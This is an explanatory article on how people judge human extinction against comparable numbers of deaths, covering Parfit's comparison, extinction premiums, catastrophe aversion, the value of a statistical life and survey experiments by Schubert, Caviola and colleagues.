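# Public judgments of human extinction versus comparable numbers of individual deaths

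## What would it mean to judge extinction worse than the deaths it involves?

If a sudden catastrophe caused human extinction today, about eight billion people would die and nobody would live after them. Philosophers have argued about how bad that would be. More recently, psychologists and economists have asked what ordinary people think, mostly by describing hypothetical disasters in surveys and asking which is worse, or how much people would pay to prevent them.

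An *extinction premium* is any badness of extinction beyond the badness of the deaths it involves. Calling extinction terrible does not show that a person sees such a premium, since eight billion deaths would be terrible whatever came afterwards. Detecting a premium takes some care, because a very large disaster can seem worse than the sum of its deaths for several reasons, most of which also apply to disasters that leave many survivors.

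### Parfit's three outcomes

Much of the research starts from a comparison near the end of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He assumed that each outcome is worse than the one before and asked which of the two differences is greater. He believed that most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the 99% war and the total war is "very much greater".

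The 99% war is an example of *near-extinction*, a catastrophe that kills most people but leaves enough survivors for humanity to recover. The *first difference* is how much worse near-extinction is than no catastrophe. The *second difference* is how much worse extinction is than near-extinction. Someone who judges the second difference greater than the first finds extinction *uniquely bad*.

With today's population, the first difference is about 7.92 billion deaths and the second is 80 million. The first is 99 times as large, so Parfit needed a reason other than the number of deaths to judge the second greater. His reason was the length of the possible future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second.

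Parfit thought two quite different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would object that extinction prevents a vast amount of future happiness. People who care little about that sum but a great deal about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community would object because the highest achievements of these kinds would have come in future centuries.

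Parfit's argument requires that the survivors of the 99% war, about 80 million people out of eight billion, could continue human history. A reader who doubts this will see that war as delayed extinction, and will therefore find the second difference small, however much they value the future.

His question also sets a high bar for finding extinction uniquely bad. Suppose that someone counts every death equally and thinks the end of humanity adds as much badness as four billion further deaths, which is an enormous extinction premium. The second difference is then worth 4.08 billion deaths (the last 80 million, plus the premium) and the first is worth 7.92 billion, so this person will still side with Parfit's majority. Finding extinction uniquely bad requires a premium of more than 7.84 billion deaths, or 98% of all the deaths in an extinction. The bar drops to 60% in the version that Schubert,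 Caviola and Faber (2019) put to the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, where the smaller catastrophe kills 80%. In both versions, judging extinction uniquely bad is evidence of a very large premium, but not judging it so is compatible with anything from no premium to a large one.

### Three sources of extra badness

A disaster could be worse than the sum of its deaths if each further death counted for more as the toll rose. This would apply to smaller disasters as well as extinction. A flood that killed 2,000 people, for example, would be more than twice as bad as one that killed 1,000.

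Another possibility is that deaths are worse when they happen together. If 10,000 people die in separate road crashes over one year and 10,000 die in a single explosion the next, the toll is the same, so a person who finds the explosion worse must be responding to the deaths happening all at once. There can be good reasons for this. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, the economists Rheinberger and Treich (2016) give the example of the US President and Vice President, who do not travel together because losing both at once would harm the country in a way that losing either alone wouldn't.

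Dying together can also make deaths less bad. Rheinberger and Treich quote a 1968 example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four has to fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. Each person has a one in four chance of dying however they divide themselves among the planes. If they each take a different plane, one of them will certainly die and three will grieve. If they all board the same plane, there is a three in four chance that no one dies, and otherwise almost no one is left to grieve. Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade them to fly together.

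The remaining source is the loss of everyone who would have lived later, along with whatever they would have done. Andreas Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The key difference seems to be that other people will outlive them. Schubert and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he considers conservative, of at least 10^16 future lives of normal length, or more than a million for every person now alive.

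Parfit's two wars have nearly the same death toll, and the deaths happen together in both, but the wars differ enormously in what comes afterwards. Comparing them is therefore a good way to detect concern about the lost future and a poor way to detect either of the other two sources.

Philosophers disagree about how to count people who never come to exist, so they also disagree about whether the lost future is a loss. Toby Ord (2020) compares several answers in *Appendix B*, on population ethics and existential risk. On the Total View, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, so the absence of a long and happy future is a loss, and probably a huge one. On a person-affecting view, adding a happy life to the world is morally neutral, because if that life never begins, nobody exists to be deprived of it. Someone who holds this view can still regard extinction as horrific because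 of the people it kills, but the absence of future generations doesn't make it worse.

Both positions have implications that are hard to accept. The Total View implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The person-affecting view faces his Non-Identity Problem. A choice of energy policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries the people alive will be different from those who would have lived under another policy. If the policy leads to a disaster that kills some of them, it has not made them worse off, provided their lives were worth living, because without it they would not have existed. Most people still think there is something wrong with choosing such a policy. Parfit looked for a theory that would handle both problems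 and admitted he had not found one.

Some reasons to care about the future don't depend on settling this. The people in Parfit's second group value knowledge, art and justice more than the number of happy lives, and some philosophers think humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, as a natural wonder might be. Still, a survey answer that gives no weight to the future is hard to interpret, because the respondent may not have thought about future generations, or may have thought about them and concluded that their absence harms no one.

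### Risks with equal expected deaths

Parfit's outcomes are certain, but the outcomes of real policies are mostly uncertain. Suppose a government must accept one of two risks. In the first, exactly 100 people will die. In the second, there is a 1% chance that 10,000 people will die and a 99% chance that nobody will. The *expected deaths* (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability) are 100 in both cases. The risks differ only in how widely the possible death tolls spread around that average.

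Rheinberger and Treich use this kind of comparison to define three attitudes. *Catastrophe aversion* is a preference for the risk whose possible death tolls are less spread out, here the 100 certain deaths. *Catastrophe acceptance* is the opposite preference, here for the 1% chance of 10,000 deaths. *Catastrophe neutrality* is indifference between the two. Despite the name, a catastrophe-accepting person need not think that 10,000 deaths are tolerable, and may just value the 99% chance that everyone lives. Schelling's family faces one expected death whether it flies together or splits up, and it chooses the wider spread by flying together.

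Economists often describe these attitudes with a disutility function, a rule that assigns a badness score to each number of deaths. A common choice is

f(d) = d^γ

where d is the number of deaths and the exponent γ (gamma) sets how fast badness grows. To score a risk, one multiplies the badness of each possible toll by its probability and adds up the results. The two risks above then come out as follows.

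| γ | 100 certain deaths | 1% chance of 10,000 deaths | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | Aversion |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | Neutrality |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | Acceptance |

A γ above 1 gives aversion, and a γ between 0 and 1 gives acceptance. Even at γ = 1.1, the gamble scores about 1.6 times as badly as the certain deaths.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for aversion with a more extreme example, which Rheinberger and Treich discuss. One problem has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and a third will certainly kill 200, so each has 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would give priority to the first because he thinks losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population at the time, is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. This corresponds to a γ above 1 in the function.

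But d^γ captures only crudely what people might care about. Rheinberger and Treich count how many people die in each possible outcome and ignore whether the deaths share a cause, a place or a moment. Their measure therefore doesn't separate the rising weight of each death from the badness of dying together. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) went further and argued that no function of the number of deaths adequately models an accident's impact on society, in part because accidents are signals of future trouble. A bus crash and a leak at a new kind of chemical plant might each kill five people, but only the leak would make people fear worse accidents in the future.

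The function d^γ is also badly suited to capturing the loss of humanity's future, because it has no jump when d reaches the whole population. For the curve alone to make the second difference greater than the first in Parfit's original comparison, γ would have to be about 69. At that exponent, a disaster that killed twice as many people as another would be hundreds of billions of billions of times as bad, which nobody believes. Concern for the future is better described as an extra amount of badness that is added only when no one is left. The size of that addition is independent of γ. A person could accept the 1% chance of 10,000 deaths without hesitation and still think extinction uniquely bad, and another could be strongly averse to large accidents and attach no value to people who are not yet born.

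### Putting a price on the risk of death

Many governments compare the cost of safety measures with the deaths they prevent by using the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), the money people would give up for small cuts in their own risk of death, expressed per death prevented. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example in which each of 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 to lower their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Across the group, this would prevent one death on average. Together they would pay 100,000 × $100, so the VSL is $10 million.

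Nobody in this example has put a price on a particular person's life, and EPA warns against reading the figure as what anyone would pay to prevent a death that is otherwise certain. Britain calls its version the "value of a prevented fatality", and HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's manual for appraising public spending, also restricts it to small changes in risk. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the current American figure as $14.2 million, for analyses with a base year of 2025.

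In a standard analysis, officials multiply the VSL by the expected number of deaths. This makes the method catastrophe-neutral by construction, as Rheinberger and Treich point out. At $14.2 million per death, preventing 100 certain deaths is worth $1.42 billion, and so is removing a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths. The method also leaves out the lost future unless the analyst adds something for it. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner did so in 2004, when he put a cost on human extinction in the year 2100. He multiplied a future population of 12 billion by a VSL of $28 million, which he had deliberately inflated to reflect the horror of extinction, and arrived at $336 quadrillion. His extinction premium is in that total, but it came from Posner's own judgment. (Economists have since applied VSL to risks from AI as well.)

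VSL figures come from two kinds of evidence. In *revealed-preference* research, economists study people's real choices, for instance by measuring how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. In a *stated-preference study*, researchers survey people about hypothetical choices or payments to infer how they value something. Respondents might say what they would pay for a safer car, or choose repeatedly between two safety programmes that differ in cost and in the deaths they prevent. Researchers use the answers to estimate how much money respondents will trade for a lower risk. Of the 26 studies behind EPA's standard value, 21 used wages and five used stated preferences.

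HM Treasury advises officials to use stated preferences, which come from surveys, only when they have no robust evidence of preferences revealed by behaviour. It warns that survey answers are often biased or inconsistent and may not reflect what people really want. Researchers studying extinction have little choice but to use surveys, since there is no market in the survival of the species from which to infer preferences.

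Even a sincere answer can be hard to interpret. Someone who offers $200 a year for a lower chance of extinction is paying to improve their own chance of survival, and perhaps that of family and strangers. The EPA notes that in many studies, people are willing to pay more for a measure that protects others as well as themselves. Some of the $200 may be for humanity's future, but the total doesn't show how much. To isolate that part, a survey would have to hold the respondent's own risk and the number of other deaths fixed, and change only whether humanity continues afterwards.

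## Do people judge extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction?

Parfit's comparison comes closer to isolating concern for the future than a question about money does, but he had no data for his prediction that most people would find the first difference greater. Schubert and colleagues put a version of his question to members of the British and American public, Oxford students, and people whose main cause was reducing the risk of extinction.

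### The basic experiment

The largest of these experiments, Study 2a, had 1,251 British participants from the survey platform Prolific. Each read one of five versions of the question. In the control version, the three outcomes were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that "immediately kills 80% of the world's population", and a catastrophe that immediately kills 100%.

The researchers dropped the word "peace" from Parfit's wording because its pleasant associations might have affected the answers, and they saw no reason to specify a nuclear war. They also lowered the smaller death toll from 99% to 80% to make humanity's recovery more plausible. With today's population, that leaves 1.6 billion survivors instead of 80 million.

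Participants first ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Only those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst went on to judge which difference was greater "in terms of badness", the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying.

In the British control group, 213 of 257 people gave the expected ranking. Only 50 of those 213 (23%) judged the second difference greater, so Parfit's prediction was correct. Study 2b repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. In its control group, 27 of the 144 people who gave the expected ranking (19%) found extinction uniquely bad. Among Oxford students in Study 2c, 24 of 65 did (37%).

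Study 3 tested whether people's answers to the question are related to how they act. The researchers recruited through the newsletter of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and through social media groups about existential risk, and kept only people who named reducing that risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 in the control group who gave the expected ranking, 24 (86%) found extinction uniquely bad.

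These people clearly answered the question differently from the general public. Schubert and colleagues suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may be a key reason people devote themselves to preventing it, but doing that work could also lead people to this view. Parfit's argument is well known among people who work on existential risk, so many of the participants had probably already encountered it and his answer.

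These percentages all leave out the people who ranked the outcomes differently: 44 in the British control group, 20 in the American one and 34 of the 99 students. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk about the experiments, Schubert (2018) advised against reading much into such answers, since online surveys always attract some that are hard to understand. That is less convincing for the students, because only 15 of 97 gave an unexpected ranking when other students read a version with a wonderful future in it. Carelessness should have been about as common in both groups, so some of the 34 probably meant what they said. They may have thought, for example, that it would be better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to live on in a ruined world.

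Someone who thinks that does not find extinction uniquely bad. Counting everyone with an unexpected ranking this way lowers the share who do find it uniquely bad to 19% of the British control group, 16% of the American one and 24% of the students. The main result still holds, but most of the gap between the students and the public disappears.

### How large a premium the question can detect

As the previous section explained, someone can have a large extinction premium and still find the first difference greater, so the four in five people who found it greater may still see extinction as especially bad. How large the premium can be while the first difference remains greater depends on the share of people who die in the near-extinction catastrophe and on how the badness of a disaster grows with its death toll.

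Let s be the share who die in near-extinction. Set the badness of everyone's death at 1, and let E be the extinction premium on the same scale. If every death counts equally, then

first difference = s

second difference = (1 − s) + E

The second is greater when E is more than 2s − 1. If s is 0.8, the premium must exceed 60% of the badness of everyone's death, which is equivalent to 4.8 billion deaths.

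If badness instead follows the curve d^γ, the first difference becomes s^γ and the second becomes 1 − s^γ + E, so the premium has to exceed 2s^γ − 1. The table gives this threshold for several values of γ, as a percentage of the badness of everyone's death.

| γ | Premium needed if near-extinction kills 80% | Premium needed if near-extinction kills 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79% | 99% |
| 1 | 60% | 98% |
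| 2 | 28% | 96% |
| 3.1 | about 0% | 94% |

The top row describes someone with strong *psychic numbing*, the weakening of concern per victim as the number of victims rises. The last 1.6 billion deaths add little for this person, so only a huge premium could make the second difference greater. In the bottom row, the curve is steep enough to make the second difference greater without any premium. This happens when s^γ < ½, or γ > ln 2 / ln(1/s), a threshold of about 3.1 in the 80% version and about 69 in Parfit's. An exponent of 3.1 is less absurd than 69, but it still makes a disaster with ten times as many deaths about 1,260 times as bad.

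Doubts about recovery raise the bar further. Suppose that every death counts equally and that a participant sees a probability p that the survivors of the 80% catastrophe will die out anyway. Near-extinction then carries part of the premium:

first difference = 0.8 + pE

second difference = 0.2 + (1 − p)E

The second difference is greater only if E, the badness of extinction beyond the deaths themselves, exceeds 0.6 / (1 − 2p), where p is the chance that the survivors die out. In a population of 8 billion, E must exceed the badness of 6 billion deaths at p = 10%, and of 9.6 billion at p = 25%. Someone who thinks the survivors have an even chance of dying out will find the first difference at least as great, however much they value the future. Lowering the toll to 80% presumably reduced doubts about recovery, but the control version did not mention recovery.

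So a participant who found the first difference greater might have been numb to the largest numbers, counted only deaths, or had a large premium that fell short of the threshold. Finding the second difference greater is more informative because it requires either a very steep curve or a premium above 4.8 billion deaths. If most people's curves are not that steep, nearly a quarter of the British participants who gave the expected ranking had a premium that large without prompting. The true share is probably a little lower, since a careless participant would choose the second difference about half the time.

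The researchers also asked only which difference was greater, not by how much. A person whose premium is worth 4.7 billion deaths therefore gives the same answer as someone indifferent to the future, even though a slight change of mind would reverse the first person's answer. In a summary of the experiments, Schubert says that lay views on the badness of extinction may be "relatively unstable", because small changes in wording shift the answers so much. The question format could explain some of this instability if many people are close to the point where their answer would switch.

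A catastrophe that killed half of humanity would be a more sensitive test. The first difference, between no catastrophe and half of humanity dying, would then involve as many deaths as the second, between half dying and everyone dying. Anyone who counted deaths equally and was confident that humanity would recover from losing half its population would judge the second difference greater if they thought extinction was at all bad beyond the deaths it involved.

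### Changing the victims, the harm and the future

The other four versions of the question help explain why so few people found extinction uniquely bad. The table shows the share who did, among those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | Existential risk reducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
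| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | – | – |
| Salience | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

In the zebra version, the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras and no people. Schubert and colleagues expected participants to feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans, and so to pay more attention to the loss of the species. They chose zebras because losing them would have little effect on people. The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose by 21 percentage points in Britain and 16 in the United States.

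This fits the idea that the control answers mostly reflect sympathy for human victims. But people are also used to thinking about wild animals as species, because conservation news is largely about which species will survive, and they may rarely think about humanity that way. The experiment doesn't show whether the result comes from weaker sympathy for the animals, greater attention to the species, or both.

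In the sterilization version, the catastrophe kills no one but leaves 80% or 100% of the world's people unable to have children. The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 47% in Britain and from 19% to 29% in the United States. The American increase fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059), so the true effect there could be modest or close to zero.

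The sterilization version is also a much more sensitive test of the extinction premium, because it involves less harm to living people. If becoming infertile is a tenth as bad for someone as dying, making everyone infertile harms the living as much as 800 million deaths would. The second difference is then greater if the premium is worth more than 480 million deaths, a tenth of what the control version requires. Still, 53% of the British participants and 71% of the Americans found the first difference greater.

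Many people therefore seem to give fairly little weight to the loss of humanity's future when nobody draws their attention to it. Some may not have realized that universal infertility would end the species, since the question did not mention extinction. Others may have assumed that medical advances would let people have children anyway.

The salience version described the same outcomes as the control version but added a reminder to consider "the long-term consequences" of each, with those words in bold. Participants read that humanity could have a long future if it avoided extinction, since it could recover even from a catastrophe that killed many people, but that it would have no future if everyone died. Half of the British participants and 39% of the Americans then found extinction uniquely bad. The death tolls were the same in both versions, so the way participants weighed additional deaths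 cannot explain the change.

In the utopia version, if there is no catastrophe, humanity has a very long future that is "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime, depression or sadness. After the 80% catastrophe, humanity eventually returns to its original size and reaches the same future. After the 100% catastrophe, no humans ever live again and "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Large majorities of the public and the students found extinction uniquely bad in this version. The increase was not significant among people devoted to reducing existential risk, because their share was already so high in the control version.

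All of these increases remain when the participants with unexpected rankings are included. If all of those participants are counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the share of British participants who find it uniquely bad is 19% in the control version, 39% in the salience version and 67% in the utopia version.

### Neglect of the long term, or a hint from the researchers?

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people asked about extinction focus on those who would die, partly because they feel strongly for these victims, and neglect what would or wouldn't happen afterwards. On this account, many participants already had some concern for the future, and the reminder in the salience version brought it to mind. Schubert pointed out in the talk that this version added no new information and only spelled out inferences participants could have made themselves.

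The reminder may also have led some participants to guess which answer the researchers wanted and to give it. The researchers asked participants to "please remember" only considerations that favour the second difference. They did not also ask them to bear in mind the 6.4 billion people who would die in the smaller catastrophe.

One check would be to give another group an equally long reminder about the victims. If the share then fell well below 23%, that would suggest that people's answers follow whatever the researchers emphasize. If it didn't change, that would support the view that everyone is already thinking about the victims. An audience member asked Schubert about a manipulation focused on suffering, and Schubert replied that the team had not considered one.

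Some of the other results are hard to explain as participants following a hint. The zebra and sterilization versions contained no advice about what to consider, but they still changed people's answers, at least in Britain. The reminder also failed to persuade half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans. People probably do neglect the future, but the salience experiment alone can't show how much of the 27-point British increase comes from that neglect.

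The utopia result is harder to interpret because the researchers changed several things at once. They made the future long and extremely good, guaranteed that humanity would recover, and mentioned the loss of knowledge and culture. Schubert and colleagues read the further increase over the salience version as evidence that people care about the quality of the future. But guaranteeing recovery would also have an effect. Participants who thought the survivors had a 25% chance of dying out would need to give extinction itself, apart from the deaths it involves, more weight than 9.6 billion deaths to judge the second difference greater. With recovery guaranteed, that threshold falls to 4.8 billion. Some people may therefore have answered differently without valuing the future more highly.

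Schubert acknowledged in the talk that doubts about recovery could help explain the control result. Schubert also called the utopia version "a very strong manipulation" and thought a weaker one might not have persuaded as many people. A useful follow-up would test a version in which humanity certainly recovers and has a future much like the present.

Low expectations of the future may also help explain the control answers. In one preliminary study that Schubert described, participants thought the future would be slightly worse than the present if humanity survived, although those in the published Study 1 expected it to be about as good. Schubert found this explanation encouraging, because pessimism about the facts should be easier to change than a deep moral conviction that extinction doesn't matter much.

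*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments on how people judge populations of different sizes and levels of happiness. In one, Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people, some with constant feelings like falling in love and the rest with constant feelings like being tortured. On average, participants wanted about 75% of the people to be happy before they thought it better for the world to exist than not. When the researchers made the happiness and suffering mild and stated that they were equally intense, the average fell to about 62%, though the most common answer was 51%.

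Someone who sets the threshold at 75% and expects a third of people in the future to be miserable has a reason to think that extinction would lose nothing of value beyond the lives of those it killed. Their answer to Parfit's question would be carefully thought out and take the long-term future into account, but they would still reverse it if they were told the future would be a utopia.

The 75% figure depends on how researchers word the question. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, an essay from the advocacy group Center for Reducing Suffering, cites a result in which people wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. In Reinstein's summary of two expert reviews for The Unjournal, a research-evaluation project, reviewer Stijn Bruers suspects that the original wording also pushed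 people towards high numbers. Caviola and colleagues asked what it would take for a world to be "overall positive", and Bruers suggests also asking what it would take for one to be overall negative.

Schubert and colleagues found that participants who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures the tendency to resist the first answer that comes to mind, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. They suggest that deliberate thinking might lead people to this view. The link is fairly weak, with an odds ratio of 1.2 in the American sample, which would raise a 30% chance of judging extinction uniquely bad to about 34%. The odds ratio printed for the British sample is 1.6, but the coefficient next to it (0.15) implies about 1.16, so the larger figure may be a misprint. The correlation also doesn't show that further reflection would change anyone's mind, since reflective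 people may differ from others in what they have read or what they value.

### Do people think it is good to add happy lives?

People who hold a person-affecting view, on which the absence of future people harms no one, have a principled reason to judge the first difference greater. One part of this view is the *intuition of neutrality*, the idea that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. As the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". If most of the public agreed, neglect would not be needed to explain the control results.

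The utopia results count against this, because they suggest that only a minority of people are firmly committed to neutrality. Someone with that commitment shouldn't change their answer on learning that the people who would never be born would have been blissfully happy, but only 23% of the British participants and 33% of the Americans still found the first difference greater in that version. A few people who hold the view might have switched for another reason, such as the loss of human knowledge and culture.

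Caviola and colleagues tested the intuition more directly by asking 157 Americans to imagine adding one person to a world of one million people whose lives were neutral, with as much happiness as suffering. Participants rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant equally good. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average, and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. Even adding a neutral person scored 4.23, slightly above the midpoint.

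Participants rated an unhappy life about as far below the midpoint as a happy one above it, although the researchers had expected them to see more harm in the unhappy life than good in the happy one. The researchers repeated the experiment with 369 Americans, each of whom imagined adding a person either to an empty world or to one with 10 billion neutral inhabitants. Participants thought a happy person improved the empty world more (5.64) than the full one (4.74). Ratings for happy and unhappy people were again about equally far from the midpoint. This time participants could say that the question made no sense to them, and fewer than 2% did.

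These are averages, however, and a large minority could have answered exactly 4 even with an average of 5.06. The second Unjournal reviewer, who is anonymous, similarly criticizes the whole paper, arguing that the average of many different moral positions may not be anyone's view. An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, gives some idea of how much people's views vary. Spears asked whether a possible child's future happiness or suffering was morally relevant to a couple's decision about having the child. Nearly 75% of participants thought both were relevant, and 15% thought only suffering was.

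If the 15% is roughly right, principled indifference to unborn happy people can explain only a small part of the control results. But people can think it good to add one happy life without thinking it a great loss if trillions of such lives never begin. Caviola and colleagues found this pattern when they asked 789 Americans to compare civilizations of different sizes that would last for millions of years. Some participants read that everyone in both civilizations would have a life of "bliss and joy", and that neither would run short of resources or room. Their answers follow, on a scale where 4 meant no preference and 7 meant a strong preference for the larger civilization.

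| Happy civilizations compared | Average answer |
|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 people | 5.12 |
| 1 million or 10 million people | 4.33 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion people | 3.71 |

By the last comparison, participants slightly preferred the smaller civilization. The median ideal size for a happy civilization was 1.5 million people, less than a five-thousandth of the present world population. Some participants mentioned overcrowding in their comments, although the researchers had tried to rule it out and had excluded those who didn't accept this. Participants may also have assumed that other people lived elsewhere. Still, these answers are very far from classical utilitarianism, under which ten times as many happy lives are ten times as good. Bostrom's 10^16 future lives would probably not sway participants like these, even if they saw the number.

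People might value humanity's continuation for reasons other than how many people will live and how happy they will be. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to choose between possible human histories. In one example, the choice was between a million people alive at any time for 300,000 years and a billion alive at any time for 300 years. The total number of people and their happiness were the same in both. People preferred the longer history with fewer people alive at any time.

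This is only a first study, presented on a conference poster, but it is closely relevant to the extinction premium. Adding up happy lives gives no reason to prefer either history, so participants must have seen value in the species lasting longer. Their view is closer to that of Parfit's second group, who cared about what humanity might still achieve, than to that of his utilitarians. An experiment about adding happy people can therefore miss part of what people think extinction would destroy.

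People seem to give the number of lives more weight when they reflect. In another experiment, Caviola and colleagues compared 1,000 extremely happy people with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 who were less happy but had lives worth living. On a scale where 4 meant that both populations were equally good, participants told to trust their intuition averaged 3.33, leaning towards the smaller population. Those told to think carefully averaged 3.91, which is almost neutral. When the researchers asked in the abstract whether it is good for people like the additional 1,000 to come into existence, the average answer was clearly yes. However, 27% of participants welcomed the extra people in the abstract and then preferred the population without them.

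So the public does not seem to have a settled view that unborn people don't count. Caviola and colleagues asked only which outcomes were better, and people might think it good to create a happy person without thinking that anyone has a duty to do so. Parfit's question is also about how bad outcomes are, so the distinction between good outcomes and duties should not affect the comparison with near-extinction. It would matter a great deal for how much people think society ought to sacrifice for future generations.

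The reviewers differ on how far to trust these findings. According to Reinstein, Bruers has "weak confidence" in the result that people reject neutrality, and expects their answers to depend on which other populations are available. The anonymous reviewer notes that in one experiment fewer than half of participants recognized that two populations contained equal total happiness. This reviewer also doubts that choices between whole populations mean much to people who have never had to make one, but adds that this inexperience is present in every version of a question, so it affects the overall level of the answers and not the differences between versions. The same applies to the extinction experiments, whose participants had never had to compare such catastrophes. The increase from 23% to 50% after a reminder is therefore better evidence than the 23% itself, provided the reminder was not simply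 a hint.

### Replications and later research

The basic finding held in three samples and, according to Schubert and colleagues, in five supplementary studies, but the same team ran all of them. Most participants were volunteers from online survey platforms, and only 35% of those in the main British study were women. In May 2025, the Oregon Research Institute began *The End of the World*, a project that will use nationally representative surveys and experiments to study American views of extinction and global catastrophe, including how different messages affect those views.

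Reminders and arguments may not have much effect outside Parfit's comparison. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a later paper, reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. When the researchers used arguments to try to change how important people considered preventing extinction relative to other social problems, these judgments proved "relatively fixed". In the salience experiment, by contrast, a few sentences doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad.

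The two results are compatible because the questions differ. A reminder about the long term could convince people that extinction is far worse than near-extinction but give them little reason to change their priorities, if they remain just as sure that extinction is unlikely or that the government can do little about it. The reminder's effect may also have been strong enough to change a close comparison between two hypothetical disasters but too weak to outweigh concerns about health care or schools. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give the same people the same reminder and then ask them both questions.

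## How much priority do people give to preventing extinction?

Someone can think extinction is far worse than near-extinction and still want the government to spend its money on something else. The priority they give to preventing extinction depends on how bad they think it would be, how likely they think it is, how much anyone can do about it, and what else the money could achieve. A low priority is therefore weak evidence about the size of a person's extinction premium, though it does show how they rank preventing extinction against other public spending, such as hospitals and schools.

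### How many people think extinction would be bad?

Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans in their Study 1 whether human extinction would be bad, and 143 (78%) said it would. On scales from 1 to 7, participants felt strongly that extinction needs to be prevented (6.01 on average) and that they have a moral obligation to prevent it (5.69).

The question had only two answers, so the other 40 people could have been indifferent to extinction or in favour of it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues offered three answers in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (*Scientific Reports*, February 2026), the published version of the working paper *Beliefs about the end of humanity*. In two American surveys and one Chinese survey, 66% to 70% of participants said extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, 21% to 27% said neither good nor bad, and 6.5% to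 9.1% said good. Most of the 40 were therefore probably indifferent.

Some of the indifferent answers may be less considered than they look. In the second American survey, 166 of 251 people called extinction bad, but 185 rated it above the midpoint when the next question asked how bad it would be. So at least 19 people called it good or neutral and then rated it as fairly bad. The second question presupposes that extinction is bad to some degree, which may have raised the ratings.

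Pessimism could explain some of the rest. In Schubert and colleagues' Study 1, participants who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (r = 0.51, or about a quarter of the variation in their ratings). The link with thinking that an additional happy person makes the world better was much weaker (r = 0.22). So people's views on extinction seem to depend more on how they expect the future to go than on their population ethics. But participants may not have been thinking of future generations, because people alive today would also lose more by dying if the coming decades were good.

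Coleman and colleagues asked more directly by giving participants a list of reasons why extinction might be bad. The three with the most support were the loss of all human progress, the failure to uphold a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who die. The first two are reasons for an extinction premium. But the list gave participants reasons they might not have thought of themselves, much as the reminder about the long term did in the earlier experiments.

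### Extinction on its own and against other problems

Participants in Study 1 also compared funding work on extinction risk with funding other areas of government, such as education, health care and social security. Their average rating was 5.43 on a scale where 4 meant equally important and 7 meant that work on extinction risk was much more important.

Coleman and colleagues got a similar answer when they asked about extinction by itself. In Study 1a, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median participant thought the world spends 2% of its income on this and should spend 11%. Participants did not have to say what the world should give up to pay for it.

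In Study 2, another 251 Americans had to rank eight problems from most important (1) to least important (8). Extinction came sixth:

| Problem | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | 2.63 |
| Poverty | 2.84 |
| Education | 3.45 |
| Homelessness | 4.18 |
| Law and order | 5.05 |
| Extinction | 5.32 |
| Transportation | 5.86 |
| Car crashes | 6.67 |

This ranking is hard to reconcile with Study 1, where participants prioritised preventing extinction over some of the same things. Preventing extinction is harder to put first when healthcare and poverty are also on the list than when the question mentions little else. The ranking probably better predicts what people would support in a budget, though a preference that depends this much on the question can't be very firm.

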